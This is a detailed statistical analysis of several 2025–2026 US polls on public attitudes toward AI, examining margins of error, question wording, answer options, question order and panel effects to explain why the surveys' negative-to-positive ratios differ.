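Quinnipiac University Poll gives a margin of error of ±2.5 points for its 2025 survey. This matches the formula for a simple random sample, so it appears to leave out the design effect, which the 2026 margin includes. If weighting reduced precision as much in 2025 as in 2026, the true margin was about ±3.1 points, and the margin on harm's 6-point lead was about ±5.6. The lead was therefore only just larger than its margin of error in 2025, but it was clear by 2026.

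On the same assumption, the 11-point rise in the share answering "harm" has a margin of error of about ±4.5 points, and the 7-point fall in "no opinion" has a margin of about ±3.2, so both changes are probably real. The 4-point fall in the share answering "good" has a margin of about ±4.4 and may be due to chance.

Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes the rise in the share of people expecting harm as "an 11% increase". The share rose from 44% to 55%, which is an increase of 11 percentage points, or 25%.

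The share of adults answering "harm" rose by 11 points, while the share answering "good" fell by 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7. These totals can't show how many people changed their answers, because Quinnipiac drew a new sample each time instead of interviewing the same people twice. The totals would be the same whether 4% of adults had switched from good to harm and 7% from no opinion to harm, or 11% had switched from good to harm and 7% from no opinion to good. Some people may also have moved in the opposite direction.

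An increase in the number of people with an opinion, split in the same proportions as before, would not explain the 2026 result. Among those who took a side in 2025, about 54% chose harm. If the additional 7% of respondents who took a side in 2026 had split the same way, the result would have been about 48% harm and 41% good.

The trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show a similar shift in views of the people and organisations leading AI development. The share of adults who thought these leaders did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. The share who said they didn't know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%, and the share who felt represented stayed at 5%. On both questions, more people were critical in 2026 and fewer were undecided, but the share of supporters did not grow.

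Americans did not report a matching change in how much AI affects them. In both years, 21% said it had a lot of impact on their day-to-day lives, and the share who said "some" fell from 32% to 29%. The more negative answers may therefore reflect what people expect from AI more than what it has already done to them.

### Excited and concerned at the same time

Earlier in the March interview, Quinnipiac University Poll asked people how excited they were about AI and then, as a separate question, how concerned they were. The results were:

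| Feeling about AI | Very (%) | Somewhat (%) | Not so (%) | Not at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 6 | 29 | 29 | 33 |
| Concerned | 38 | 42 | 10 | 8 |

Quinnipiac found that 35% of adults were at least somewhat excited about AI and 80% were at least somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both, which is at least 43% of the excited group. If every excited person was also concerned, the overlap would be 35% of adults.

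Pew's question doesn't show this overlap, since people who were not more excited than concerned may still have felt some excitement. Similarly, Quinnipiac's good-or-harm question doesn't show how many of the people who expected more good were also concerned. In that survey, 34% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives, but only 20% were unconcerned about AI or gave no answer about concern. So at least 14% of adults, or four in ten of those who expected more good, were also concerned.

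Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 12% were very excited about it and 50% were very concerned, both well above the national figures.

Quinnipiac's separate questions about excitement and concern make Americans look less one-sided than Pew's single question does, but only if mild feelings are counted. More than six times as many people were very concerned as very excited, and a third were not excited at all.

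### Speaking to an interviewer

People may give a more polite or respectable answer to a stranger on the telephone than on a screen. Pew Research Center tested this in *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) by randomly assigning about 3,000 members of its panel to answer the same questions by telephone or online. Across 60 questions, the results differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points. People on the telephone were more likely to say they were very satisfied with their family and social lives, while people online were harsher about politicians.

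It isn't obvious which answer about AI would sound more respectable, so the effect may be small here. If people soften their views of AI on the telephone as they soften their views of politicians, Quinnipiac's poll understates hostility to AI. Telephone interviewing could have created the lead of harm over good only by moving more than 10% of adults from good to harm, a large effect compared with those in Pew's experiment.

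People on the telephone also hear the answers instead of reading them, and the last one is freshest in their minds. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues analysed 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys in which interviewers read out two answers in different orders (*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, 2007). Where the order mattered, it mostly helped the answer that people heard last. In Quinnipiac's question, that answer is "more harm than good". According to the method sheet for Quinnipiac's May 2026 survey, interviewers ask questions as they appear in the published results, so the order probably didn't vary. The order may have slightly raised the share of people who chose harm, but it can't explain the change since 2025, when the order was the same.

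### The questions that came first

The good-or-harm question was number 22 in the March survey. Quinnipiac numbers its questions in the order interviewers ask them and publishes the results in several releases. *More Voters Think War with Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the first 15, which covered President Trump, the two parties, the war, the economy and household finances. The last two of these were about the price of gasoline and the difficulty of paying an unexpected $1,000 bill. Interviewers then asked about AI, starting with knowledge, excitement, concern, the pace of development, trust and AI's current impact, followed by good and harm.

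Earlier questions can affect later answers by putting people in a certain mood or reminding them of certain facts. In a December 2008 example from Pew's guide *Writing Survey Questions*, 88% of people who had just been asked whether they approved of President George W. Bush were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who weren't asked that first. An earlier question can also have the opposite effect if people feel they have already made their point and turn to other considerations.

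Quinnipiac changed the order of its questions between the two surveys, which could account for part of the change in answers. In 2026, everyone had recently rated their concern about AI when they were asked the good-or-harm question. In 2025, no question about concern, excitement or pace came before it. Interviewers had just asked how often people used tools such as ChatGPT and, unless they never did, what they used them for, so many people had just been thinking about ways AI was useful to them.

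Two findings give reason to doubt that question order explains most of the 11-point rise. The question about trust in AI's information also came after the concern question in 2026 but not in 2025, and its results barely changed. Gallup, using its own set of questions, found a similar rise over about the same period. But Pew found almost no change in concern, so the size of the shift in opinion remains uncertain. Quinnipiac could measure the effect of question order by asking the concern question first for only a random half of respondents.

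### More use, no more trust

More people reported using AI even as views of its effect on daily life worsened. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share who had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. The share using them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and to create images from 16% to 24%.

A change in the interview may have inflated these increases. In 2025, anyone who said they never used AI tools skipped the list of activities, and Quinnipiac counted them as non-users. In 2026, interviewers read the list to everyone, so a person who would have said "never" could hear "researching topics" and remember using AI for that once. But other surveys suggest that much of the growth is real. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 68% of people said they used AI for personal purposes,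 up from 45% in late 2024.

Trust hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The share of adults who thought they could trust the information AI generates most or almost all of the time fell from 22% to 21%. The share who thought they could hardly ever trust it rose from 24% to 27%, but a rise that small may be due to chance. The Decoder's headline, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, is right about use but overstates the fall in trust.

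At least 27% of adults had used AI for research but trusted its information only some of the time or hardly ever. They made up more than half of those who had used it for research. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University who worked on the poll, called the contrast between use and trust "striking" and said that Americans were adopting AI with "deep hesitation". Jaiswal attributed their wariness to uncertainty, low trust, too little regulation and fear about jobs. This is plausible, but the poll did not ask people for their reasons.

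Low trust in AI's information doesn't necessarily mean hostility to AI, because a person can use a chatbot for a starting point and then check what it says. Brian O'Neill, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, made a similar point about the almost identical trust figures in the Quinnipiac University Poll's 2025 release. He called it "reassuring" that people were sceptical of a research tool that makes mistakes.

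Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers University report, has a simpler explanation for why people use AI they don't fully trust. She says they take it up because it is useful, convenient or expected of them, and none of these reasons requires full trust. In the Rutgers survey, 31% said their job required them to use it. Use and distrust also occur together outside the United States. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

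In 2025, 74% of the people who used AI very often thought it would do more good than harm in their lives, compared with 20% of those who never used it. This gap doesn't show that using AI makes people like it, because people who already liked AI were probably quicker to take it up. Opinion may have failed to improve as use grew because the newer users were less enthusiastic than the early ones, or because some of the early ones changed their minds.

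## Annenberg: the effect on the country over ten years, asked twice of the same people

In the summer of 2026, 39% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, and 18% expected a positive one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had asked nearly all of the same people the same question a few months earlier, so its results also show how much individuals changed their answers.

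Annenberg asks what people think "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" over that period, and offers five answers.

| Answer | February–March 2026 (%) | June–July 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7 | 8 |
| Somewhat positive | 11 | 10 |
| Equally positive and negative | 32 | 35 |
| Somewhat negative | 20 | 18 |
| Very negative | 22 | 21 |
| Not sure, or refused | 9 | 8 |

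In the summer survey, the middle answer was the most common and "very negative" was second. More than twice as many people chose "very negative" as "very positive".

Annenberg's spring figures, 42% negative and 17% positive, are close to the 40% and 16% that Pew Research Center found in February for AI's effect on society over 20 years. The two organisations use separate panels, so the result is unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of one panel.

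Annenberg surveyed 1,320 members of its panel in the summer, a few of them by telephone. SSRS, the survey company that recruited the panel, admitted only US citizens, so Roser's description of the sample as US adults is slightly too broad.

### How uneven weights reduce precision

Because of a design effect of 1.67, Annenberg's 1,320 interviews are only about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample, which gives a margin of error of ±3.5 points. Su, Boote and Olzinski (2024), in *Institutions of Democracy National Panel Methods Report*, give the formula that SSRS used for the panel's first survey. If each of *n* respondents has a weight *w*, the design effect is

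*n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)².

When all the weights are equal, the design effect is 1. If a survey has four respondents, three with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 3, the weights add up to 6 and their squares to 12. The design effect is then 4 × 12/36, or 1.33, which means the four interviews are only as precise as three equally weighted ones.

Annenberg's weights are uneven partly because some people are much harder to recruit than others. In that first survey in May 2024, people with a college degree made up 52% of respondents but 36% of adult citizens. People with no education beyond high school made up 20% of respondents and 36% of adult citizens, even though SSRS made a special effort to recruit those without a diploma. After weighting, the average respondent in the less educated group counted more than twice as much as the average graduate.

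The 21-point gap between negative and positive answers has a margin of error of about ±5 points, using Le and colleagues' method and an effective sample of 790, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

### Comparing each person's two answers

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its spring respondents again in the summer, or 93% of the spring sample. Interviewing the same people again makes it much less likely that a change in the total comes from a change in who answered.

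The share of all respondents who gave a negative answer fell 2.4 points, from 41.9% to 39.5%. Among those interviewed twice, the average change was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to +2.3 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The interval includes zero, so Annenberg detected no shift. The data are consistent with a fall of as much as 5 points or a rise of about 2.

Annenberg found little change between its two surveys. This is compatible with the Gallup and Quinnipiac findings that opinion became more negative between spring 2025 and spring 2026, because Annenberg first asked its question near the end of that period. Quinnipiac also found little change when it repeated its question in September.

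An average change near zero could mean that hardly anyone changed their answer, or that many people did and the changes cancelled out. Annenberg doesn't publish the number who switched, but the width of its interval allows a rough estimate. Let *a* be the share of people who moved to a negative answer and *b* the share who moved away from one. The average change is *a* − *b*, and its margin of error, half the width of the interval, is 3.7 points. If the design effect is again 1.67, the effective sample is about 743, and

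0.037 ≈ 1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/743).

Since *a* − *b* is −0.014, *a* + *b* must be about 0.265. So roughly 13% of people moved to a negative answer and 14% moved away from one. That 14% was about a third of those who were negative in the spring. Many of the people who changed their answers probably changed them only slightly, for example from "somewhat negative" to "equally positive and negative".

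### The rise in opposition to data centers

Annenberg also asked whether people would oppose or support new data centers in their area, meaning the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Strong opposition accounted for all of the increase, rising from 31% to 44%.

Among people interviewed twice, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 16.1. The same calculation as before suggests that about 19% of people moved into opposition and 7% moved out of it. About a quarter of people therefore changed category on each question, but on AI's effect on the country, the moves in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The data center result also shows that the survey could detect a large change in opinion.

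Public First's polls for Politico found a similar trend. The share opposed to a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026). The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that 65% opposed having one in their area.

The level of opposition depends on which answers a survey offers. In early March, while Annenberg's spring survey was under way, Gallup found 71% opposed to AI data centers in their area and 27% in favor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Annenberg found 49% opposed, but 30% of its respondents chose "neither". Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same as in Gallup's survey.

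Researchers disagree about how much the rise in opposition to data centers has to do with AI itself. In *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), published by the technology think tank ITIF, Seb Wride, head of research at Public First, says the rise reflects "growing concern about AI in general". In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), research analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. stresses that expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed "essentially unchanged" while opposition rose.

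Annenberg's results count against Wride's explanation, at least for these four months, since the same people did not become more negative about AI's effect on the country. Opposition was also about as common among frequent users of AI (60%) as among people who had not used it in the past month (64%). But people may have become concerned about AI earlier and only later directed that concern at local data centers. By the summer, protesters were rallying against data centers in dozens of states.

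### Settled views or answers made up on the spot

The correlation between people's spring and summer answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. The spring answers therefore account for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the summer ones. The figure covers 1,089 people and apparently leaves out anyone who was unsure or refused to answer in either survey, so it probably makes the public's views look a little more settled than they are.

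Political scientists have argued about what such a figure means since Philip Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Converse used a study that interviewed the same Americans several times over four years. Only about 13 in 20 took the same side of a typical policy question in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

Converse concluded that large parts of the public had no real opinion on many issues but gave an answer anyway. He proposed a "black and white" model in which some people hold a stable opinion and everyone else answers at random. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted the other questions less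 well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

If this model held for AI, and the two groups gave the same mix of answers overall, the correlation would equal the share of people with a stable opinion. About 64% of those who answered twice would have a stable opinion, and the other 36% would be answering at random.

Christopher Achen, Robert Erikson and others replied that most people have stable attitudes but survey questions measure them badly. Someone who thinks AI will do slightly more harm than good has to decide whether that counts as "somewhat negative" or "equally positive and negative", and may decide differently in March and July without changing their mind. On this view, 0.64 means about 64% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people and the rest is measurement error, assuming nobody's attitude changed in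 between.

Both theories can therefore produce the same correlation. A third survey would help to show how much real change there was, because if people changed their minds gradually, their oldest answers would be the worst predictors of their newest ones. Converse instead found that people's first and second answers predicted their third equally well. But both theories predict that too, so the finding doesn't show which is right.

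Answers to Annenberg's other questions suggest that measurement error is part of the explanation. The correlation between the two surveys was 0.66 for how often people said they had used AI in the past month, hardly higher than for their opinion of its effect on the country. It was only 0.56 for how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. The total amount a person has heard can't go down, yet the share who said "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%. Some people may have been thinking only of recent news, but others must have chosen a different answer to describe much the same experience.

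In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people have conflicting thoughts about each issue, rather than a single fixed attitude, and answer with whichever come to mind at that moment. Recent news or an earlier question can affect which thoughts those are. In one experiment they cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% among those who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia.

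This theory fits AI well. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more of Annenberg's respondents expected a positive effect than a negative one, so someone might answer differently after reading about a new drug than after hearing about layoffs. They would have real reasons for both answers, and wouldn't be answering at random or hiding a true opinion.

The correlation of 0.64 doesn't show which theory is right, and it is hard to compare with the older results. Converse measured correlation in a way that usually gives lower figures, and he waited two years between interviews, while Annenberg waited four months. Zaller and Feldman report that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to two typical questions after six months, but Annenberg doesn't publish the equivalent percentage.

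None of the three theories implies that the negative lead is an illusion. People who answer at random should choose the positive and negative sides about equally often, unless the order of the answers sways them, so they would make the lead smaller. Measurement error that is as likely to push an answer up as down would also make it smaller. If people answer with whatever comes to mind, the lead means negative thoughts about AI come to mind more often than positive ones. That would be a real fact about public opinion, though a long run of good news could change it.

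People may also hold a firm view that they can't easily express in a survey. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a reassessment of his earlier work, the political scientist John Zaller says that his model remains sound but that he had underestimated the force of such opinions. Someone could feel steadily uneasy about AI and still hesitate each time they're asked how it will affect the country over ten years.

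### Whether repeated surveys change the answers

Surveying people repeatedly may change their answers, which is called panel conditioning. A question about AI could prompt someone to follow the news about it and form an opinion. Annenberg's panel began with the centre's 26th survey, in May 2024, and the summer 2026 survey was the 38th, so some members may have answered 13 surveys.

Amaya, Hatley and Lau tested this on Pew's panel in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021). After a survey about news in November 2019, they stopped asking 1,000 randomly chosen members about the subject and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on it. In August 2020, 57% of the first group and 50% of the second said they followed government and current affairs most of the time. The researchers found no sign that the extra surveys had made people more interested in politics.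 They thought the second group had probably answered more honestly, because people come to trust the pollster and feel less need to look well informed. But the researchers could not rule out that people in that group were tired or rushing.

Something similar may have affected the answers to Annenberg's question about AI use. The share who reported using AI at least a few times in the past month fell from 67% to 59% between the spring and summer surveys, although other pollsters have found use growing from year to year. Summer holidays may also explain the drop, since students and office workers may use AI less when they are away.

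It is harder to say which way conditioning would push opinions of AI's effect on the country. The summer survey included only 79 people who had not taken part in the spring. Assuming the same design effect, a percentage for that group would have a margin of error of about ±14 points, too wide to show whether answering the question once had changed how people answered it again.

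## Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post: good or bad for society

In October 2026, 57% of US adults said that AI is bad for society and 42% said that it is good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). This survey has both the largest negative share and the largest positive share of the five in Roser's chart, because almost everyone took a side.

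Ipsos surveyed 2,545 members of its KnowledgePanel from 9 to 13 October. Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of error of ±2 points for questions asked of everyone and ±2.8 points for those asked of a random half of the sample. By Le and colleagues' method, the margin on the 15-point gap between "bad" and "good" answers would be about ±4 points if everyone was asked the question and ±5.5 points if half were. Either way, the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

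The gap is still the narrowest of the five surveys, both in percentage points and as a ratio. Ipsos found 1.4 negative answers for every positive one, compared with 1.6 in Quinnipiac's March poll and 5.8 in Pew's June survey.

The questionnaire opened with the midterm elections, then three weeks away. Ipsos also asked which party people trusted more to handle various issues, and a random half of the sample had AI on their list. On AI, 49% trusted neither party, the highest figure for any of the 13 issues. Corruption in government came next, at 41%. Some people in that half may therefore have been thinking of AI as a political problem when they reached the question about society. Ipsos could check whether this mattered by comparing the two halves' answers.

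### Undecided people on a scale with two sides

The survey offered no middle answer, and the "bad" and "good" answers add up to 99%. Quinnipiac didn't offer one either, but 11% of the people it telephoned told the interviewer they had no opinion. In Ipsos's online survey, undecided people had to skip the question, and very few did. People who think AI's benefits and harms balance out, or who have never thought much about it, probably chose one of the milder "good" or "bad" answers.

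If these people split evenly, the gap in points would stay the same and the ratio would shrink. For example, Pew Research Center's February figures for AI's effect on society were 40% negative and 16% positive. Splitting the remaining 44% evenly would make them 62% and 38%. The gap would still be 24 points, but the ratio of negative to positive would fall from 2.5 to 1.6.

Ipsos's result is more favourable to AI than that. To get from Pew's figures to 57% and 42%, the negative side would have to gain about 17 points and the positive side 26, so around 60% of the people who took neither side would have to choose "good". However, Pew asked about the next 20 years rather than the present.

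The difference in time frame probably isn't the whole explanation. When Ipsos asked elsewhere about AI's current impact on society and let people call it mixed, 35% said negative and 10% positive. To get from those figures to the October ones, about 60% of the others would again have to choose positive. YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" in an opt-in poll in March and found 47% negative and 16% positive. Its positive share also differed from Ipsos's October figure by much more than its negative share did.

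Gallup's and Quinnipiac's 2025 results showed the same pattern. None of these comparisons is a split-sample experiment, and the surveys differ in more than their answer options. But they all suggest that people in the middle lean positive when they have to choose.

The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans are enthusiastic about AI. It probably includes many who would have said "equally" if they could. But it is not unusual for a good-or-bad question. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that 37% of voters in a Fox News poll called AI good for society in general.

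### How strong the feelings are

On Ipsos's scale, 17% of adults rated AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% rated it "extremely good". Roser cites these figures as evidence that strong feelings about AI are mostly negative, and ABC News concludes that "intensity lies with the pessimists".

Without the extreme answers, each side has 40%, so the whole 15-point lead comes from the people at the two ends of the scale. They make up the remaining fifth of adults, and most of them were very negative. Rounding could hide a difference of a point or two between the two 40% groups, and sampling error could hide a slightly larger one.

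About 7 to 12 people said AI was "extremely bad" for society for each person who said it was "extremely good". The ratio is uncertain because the "extremely good" share is so small that rounding affects it substantially. People were also far more likely to call AI extremely bad than extremely good for themselves personally, although the overall result on that question was a tie.

Annenberg's question about the next ten years, which is in Roser's chart, provides a second test. Two polls that are not in the chart also use scales with clear end points. One is by YouGov. The other, by Napolitan News Service (2025), asked 1,000 registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" are good or bad for America.

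| Survey | Strongest negative answer | Strongest positive answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, October 2026 | Extremely bad: 17% | Extremely good: 2% | 8.5 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Very negative: 21% | Very positive: 8% | 2.6 |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Entirely negative: 14% | Entirely positive: 3% | 4.7 |
| Napolitan, December 2025 | Very bad: 16% | Very good: 15% | 1.1 |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results support Roser but are less dramatic than Ipsos's. The 13-point gap between "very negative" and "very positive" has a margin of error of about ±3.6 points, and it was about as large in the spring. But four times as many people chose the most positive answer as in Ipsos's survey.

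Part of the reason may be that "extremely" is a stronger word than "very". The wording can't be the whole reason, because the most negative answer was only slightly less common in Ipsos's survey than in Annenberg's. The time frame may matter too. A person who hopes that AI will cure diseases within ten years can expect a very positive effect without thinking that AI is extremely good for society today. Among the people who used AI most, the two most extreme answers were about equally common in Annenberg's survey, with 16% very positive and 13% very negative.

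The Napolitan poll is an exception. Strong opinions were evenly split, and so were the totals, at 41% good and 40% bad. Its wording probably helps explain this, since naming ChatGPT makes people think of a product many find useful rather than, say, surveillance or automated weapons. The poll also covered only registered voters and is ten months older than Ipsos's. Opinion in this series had been changing quickly. Five months before this poll, 48% had said good and 28% bad. The poll shows that strong opinions about chatbots can be evenly split even when strong opinions about AI as a whole are not.

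An extreme answer also doesn't necessarily reflect a strong feeling. Someone may be firmly convinced that AI is somewhat bad for society, while someone else may tick "extremely bad" and give it no further thought. Ipsos and Annenberg measured how far people's judgements were from neutral, but not how much people cared about AI or how certain they were. Quinnipiac asked separately about concern and excitement, which are closer to what Roser means by feelings, and found more than six times as many people very concerned as very excited.

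Roser's statement therefore holds for AI in general in every survey in the chart that allows a test. However, it describes a minority of adults, since 19% chose one end or the other of Ipsos's scale and 29% did so on Annenberg's.

### The risks and benefits people expect

Ipsos also asked about particular things that could follow from the growth of AI. For possible harms, people could say that there was a "high risk", and for possible benefits a "big chance". ABC News reports these results:

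| Possible result of AI's growth | High risk (%) | Big chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73 | – |
| Many jobs disappear | 65 | – |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62 | – |
| Economic inequality increases | 54 | – |
| Humans become extinct | 33 | – |
| Everyday tasks become easier | – | 34 |
| The US dominates AI technology | – | 30 |
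| People become more productive | – | 20 |
| AI creates many new jobs | – | 13 |

Four of the five harms are each expected by a majority of respondents, and none of the benefits comes close to a majority. The fifth harm, the end of the human species, is expected by about as many respondents as the most widely expected benefit.

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because "high risk" and "big chance" are different thresholds. People tend to judge a risk by how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A one-in-five chance of a plane crash is a very high risk, but few people would call a one-in-five chance of sunshine a big chance. A person could therefore see a high risk of hacking and no big chance of easier everyday tasks, yet think the easier tasks are more likely. The different wording probably makes the harms look more widely expected than they would if Ipsos had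 asked how likely each outcome was.

Comparisons within a single question avoid this problem, and they don't favour AI either. While 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, 38% saw little or no chance. For the creation of many new jobs, the figures were 13% and 52%.

The productivity result is striking because saving time is one of the main reasons people give for using AI at work. Some respondents may have taken "more productive" to mean that people themselves would become more capable, whereas AI can leave people with less practice at the tasks it makes easier. That reading fits with the 62% who saw a high risk that people would be unable to make decisions without AI, and with the worry about losing human skills that Pew found in 2025.

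Some people see a high risk in AI and still call it good. The 73% who saw a high risk of hacking and the 42% who called AI good for society add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must hold both views. That is more than a third of those who called AI good. A web survey from October 2025 (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 48.6% of adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but people who give that answer, like those who expressed concern in Pew's survey, can still want the technology.

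Many of the people who called AI good must also have had modest expectations. At least 8% of adults called it good without seeing a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, the most popular benefit in the table, and at least 22% did so without seeing a big chance that it would raise productivity. They may have seen some chance of these benefits, or had others in mind. The four benefits in the table don't include medical research, where Annenberg found that most people expected AI to have a positive effect.

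## What the five surveys have in common and where they differ

The table sets the five results from Roser's chart side by side, starting with the most lopsided.

| Survey, 2026 | Negative (%) | Middle answer (%) | Positive (%) | Ratio | Net score | Negative share of those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52 | 37 | 9 | 5.8 | −43 | 85 |
| Gallup, May | 39 | 52 | 9 | 4.3 | −30 | 81 |
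| Annenberg, June–July | 39 | 35 | 18 | 2.2 | −21 | 68 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55 | Not offered | 34 | 1.6 | −21 | 62 |
| Ipsos, October | 57 | Not offered | 42 | 1.4 | −15 | 58 |

The last column is the negative percentage divided by the negative and positive percentages together. For Pew, that is 52/(52 + 9), or 85%.

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every survey, and each lead is at least two and a half times its margin of error. But the leads vary so much that someone who saw only Pew's result would think AI has hardly any supporters, while someone who saw only Ipsos's would think the country is divided. A majority gave a negative answer in the Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos surveys, but only 39% did in Gallup's and Annenberg's.

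The three measures make different assumptions about the people in the middle. The net score is the right one to use if those people would split evenly when pressed. With *N* for the negative share, *P* for the positive share and *M* for the middle, an even split gives

(*N* + *M*/2) − (*P* + *M*/2) = *N* − *P*,

so the net score stays the same. The last column stays the same if people in the middle would split in the same proportions as everyone else. So does the ratio, which contains the same information in another form: a ratio of 5.8 to 1 means that 5.8 out of every 6.8 people who took a side were negative, or 85%.

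The Annenberg and Quinnipiac surveys both have a net score of −21, but 57% of people took a side in Annenberg's and 89% did in Quinnipiac's. If the people who didn't take a side had split in the same proportions as those who did, the net scores would have been −37 and −24.

Averaging the five results would make little sense because each survey used a different question, whereas the election polls that people average all estimate the same number.

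### The effect of the answers on offer

In the surveys that offered a middle answer, 9% to 18% of adults chose the positive side, compared with 34% to 42% in those that didn't. The negative share varied less, from 39% to 52% with a middle answer and from 55% to 57% without one. On average, the positive share was 26 points higher without a middle answer, and the negative share was 13 points higher. Roser's "more than five to one" therefore reflects how Pew asked the question as much as what Americans think.

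Pew would have found more negative than positive views even without a middle answer. If all 37% who chose that answer had instead picked "more excited than concerned", the positive side would have had 46%, against 52% for the negative side. Gallup and Annenberg would each have found a tie if about 80% of the people in the middle had gone to the positive side.

The comparisons with Ipsos's October result suggested that about 60% of people who didn't take a side would choose the positive one if they had to. If that were true of the middle group in each survey, the negative share of those who took a side would be 68% for Pew, 60% for Gallup and 58% for Annenberg. The five surveys would then range from 58% to 68% instead of 58% to 85%. But the 60% is rough and comes partly from the Ipsos result itself, so the calculation shows only that the answer options could account for most of the differences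 between the surveys.

The five surveys also differ in other ways, any of which could have affected the results, so comparing them is not a controlled test of this point. Pew asked about feelings, Gallup about what AI does now, Quinnipiac about people's own daily lives, Annenberg about the country over ten years, and Ipsos about society. The interviews took place between March and October, and Quinnipiac conducted its interviews by telephone.

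Two YouGov polls come closer to an experiment. YouGov asked about AI's effects on society twice, about three weeks apart, but offered different answers. In early March 2026, people could say that the effects would be "equally positive and negative", and the other answers ranged from entirely positive to entirely negative. In the second poll, YouGov's *AI* (2026), the middle answer was "neither positive nor negative", and the others ranged from "very positive" to "very negative".

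| YouGov poll, 2026 | Negative (%) | Middle answer (%) | Positive (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 March, "equally" | 47 | 27 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 31 March–2 April, "neither" | 46 | 17 | 31 | 1.5 |

The positive share almost doubled, while the negative share hardly changed. It is very unlikely that so many people changed their minds in three weeks, all in the same direction.

The most likely explanation is that people who expect large benefits and somewhat smaller harms can choose "equally positive and negative" on the first scale, but would find "neither" a strange description of their view, so on the second scale they would probably choose "somewhat positive". The labels on the positive side also changed, and "somewhat positive" is milder than "mostly positive". YouGov would have to change one thing at a time to separate the two effects. It is also unclear why the share of negative answers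 didn't grow, since the same reasoning should apply to people who expect slightly more harm than benefit.

The second YouGov poll is an exception to the pattern in Roser's chart. It offered a middle answer, but 31% of respondents still gave a positive one, nearly as many as in the Quinnipiac poll, which had no middle answer. The wording of the middle answer seems to matter about as much as whether one is offered.

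### Feelings now and expectations for later

Differences in the answer options can't explain all the variation between the surveys, because Pew Research Center got two quite different results from questions with similar middle answers. In February 2026, Pew asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years and got 2.5 negative answers for every positive one. In June, it asked about concern and excitement and got 5.8 negative answers for every positive one. Both surveys used the same panel, and Pew's trend gives no reason to think that opinion changed that much in four months.

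One difference is that "excited" describes a strong feeling, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it. "Concerned" is a weaker word, and even an enthusiast may have some concerns. The two words are not exact opposites, as "positive" and "negative" are, and pairing them probably favors negative answers.

YouGov's April poll gives some support to this. YouGov asked people to tick all the words from a list of ten that described how they felt about advances in AI. The table groups nine of the words, and 11% ticked the tenth, "indifferent".

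| Wary or negative | Ticked by (%) | Interested or positive | Ticked by (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 54 | Curious | 31 |
| Concerned | 47 | Hopeful | 23 |
| Skeptical | 38 | Impressed | 21 |
| Scared | 23 | Excited | 16 |
| Overwhelmed | 14 | | |

In YouGov's survey, more people were curious, hopeful or impressed than excited. There were 2.9 concerned people for every excited one, about half the ratio in Pew's June survey. Both surveys used the words "concerned" and "excited", but only Pew's respondents had to weigh one feeling against the other.

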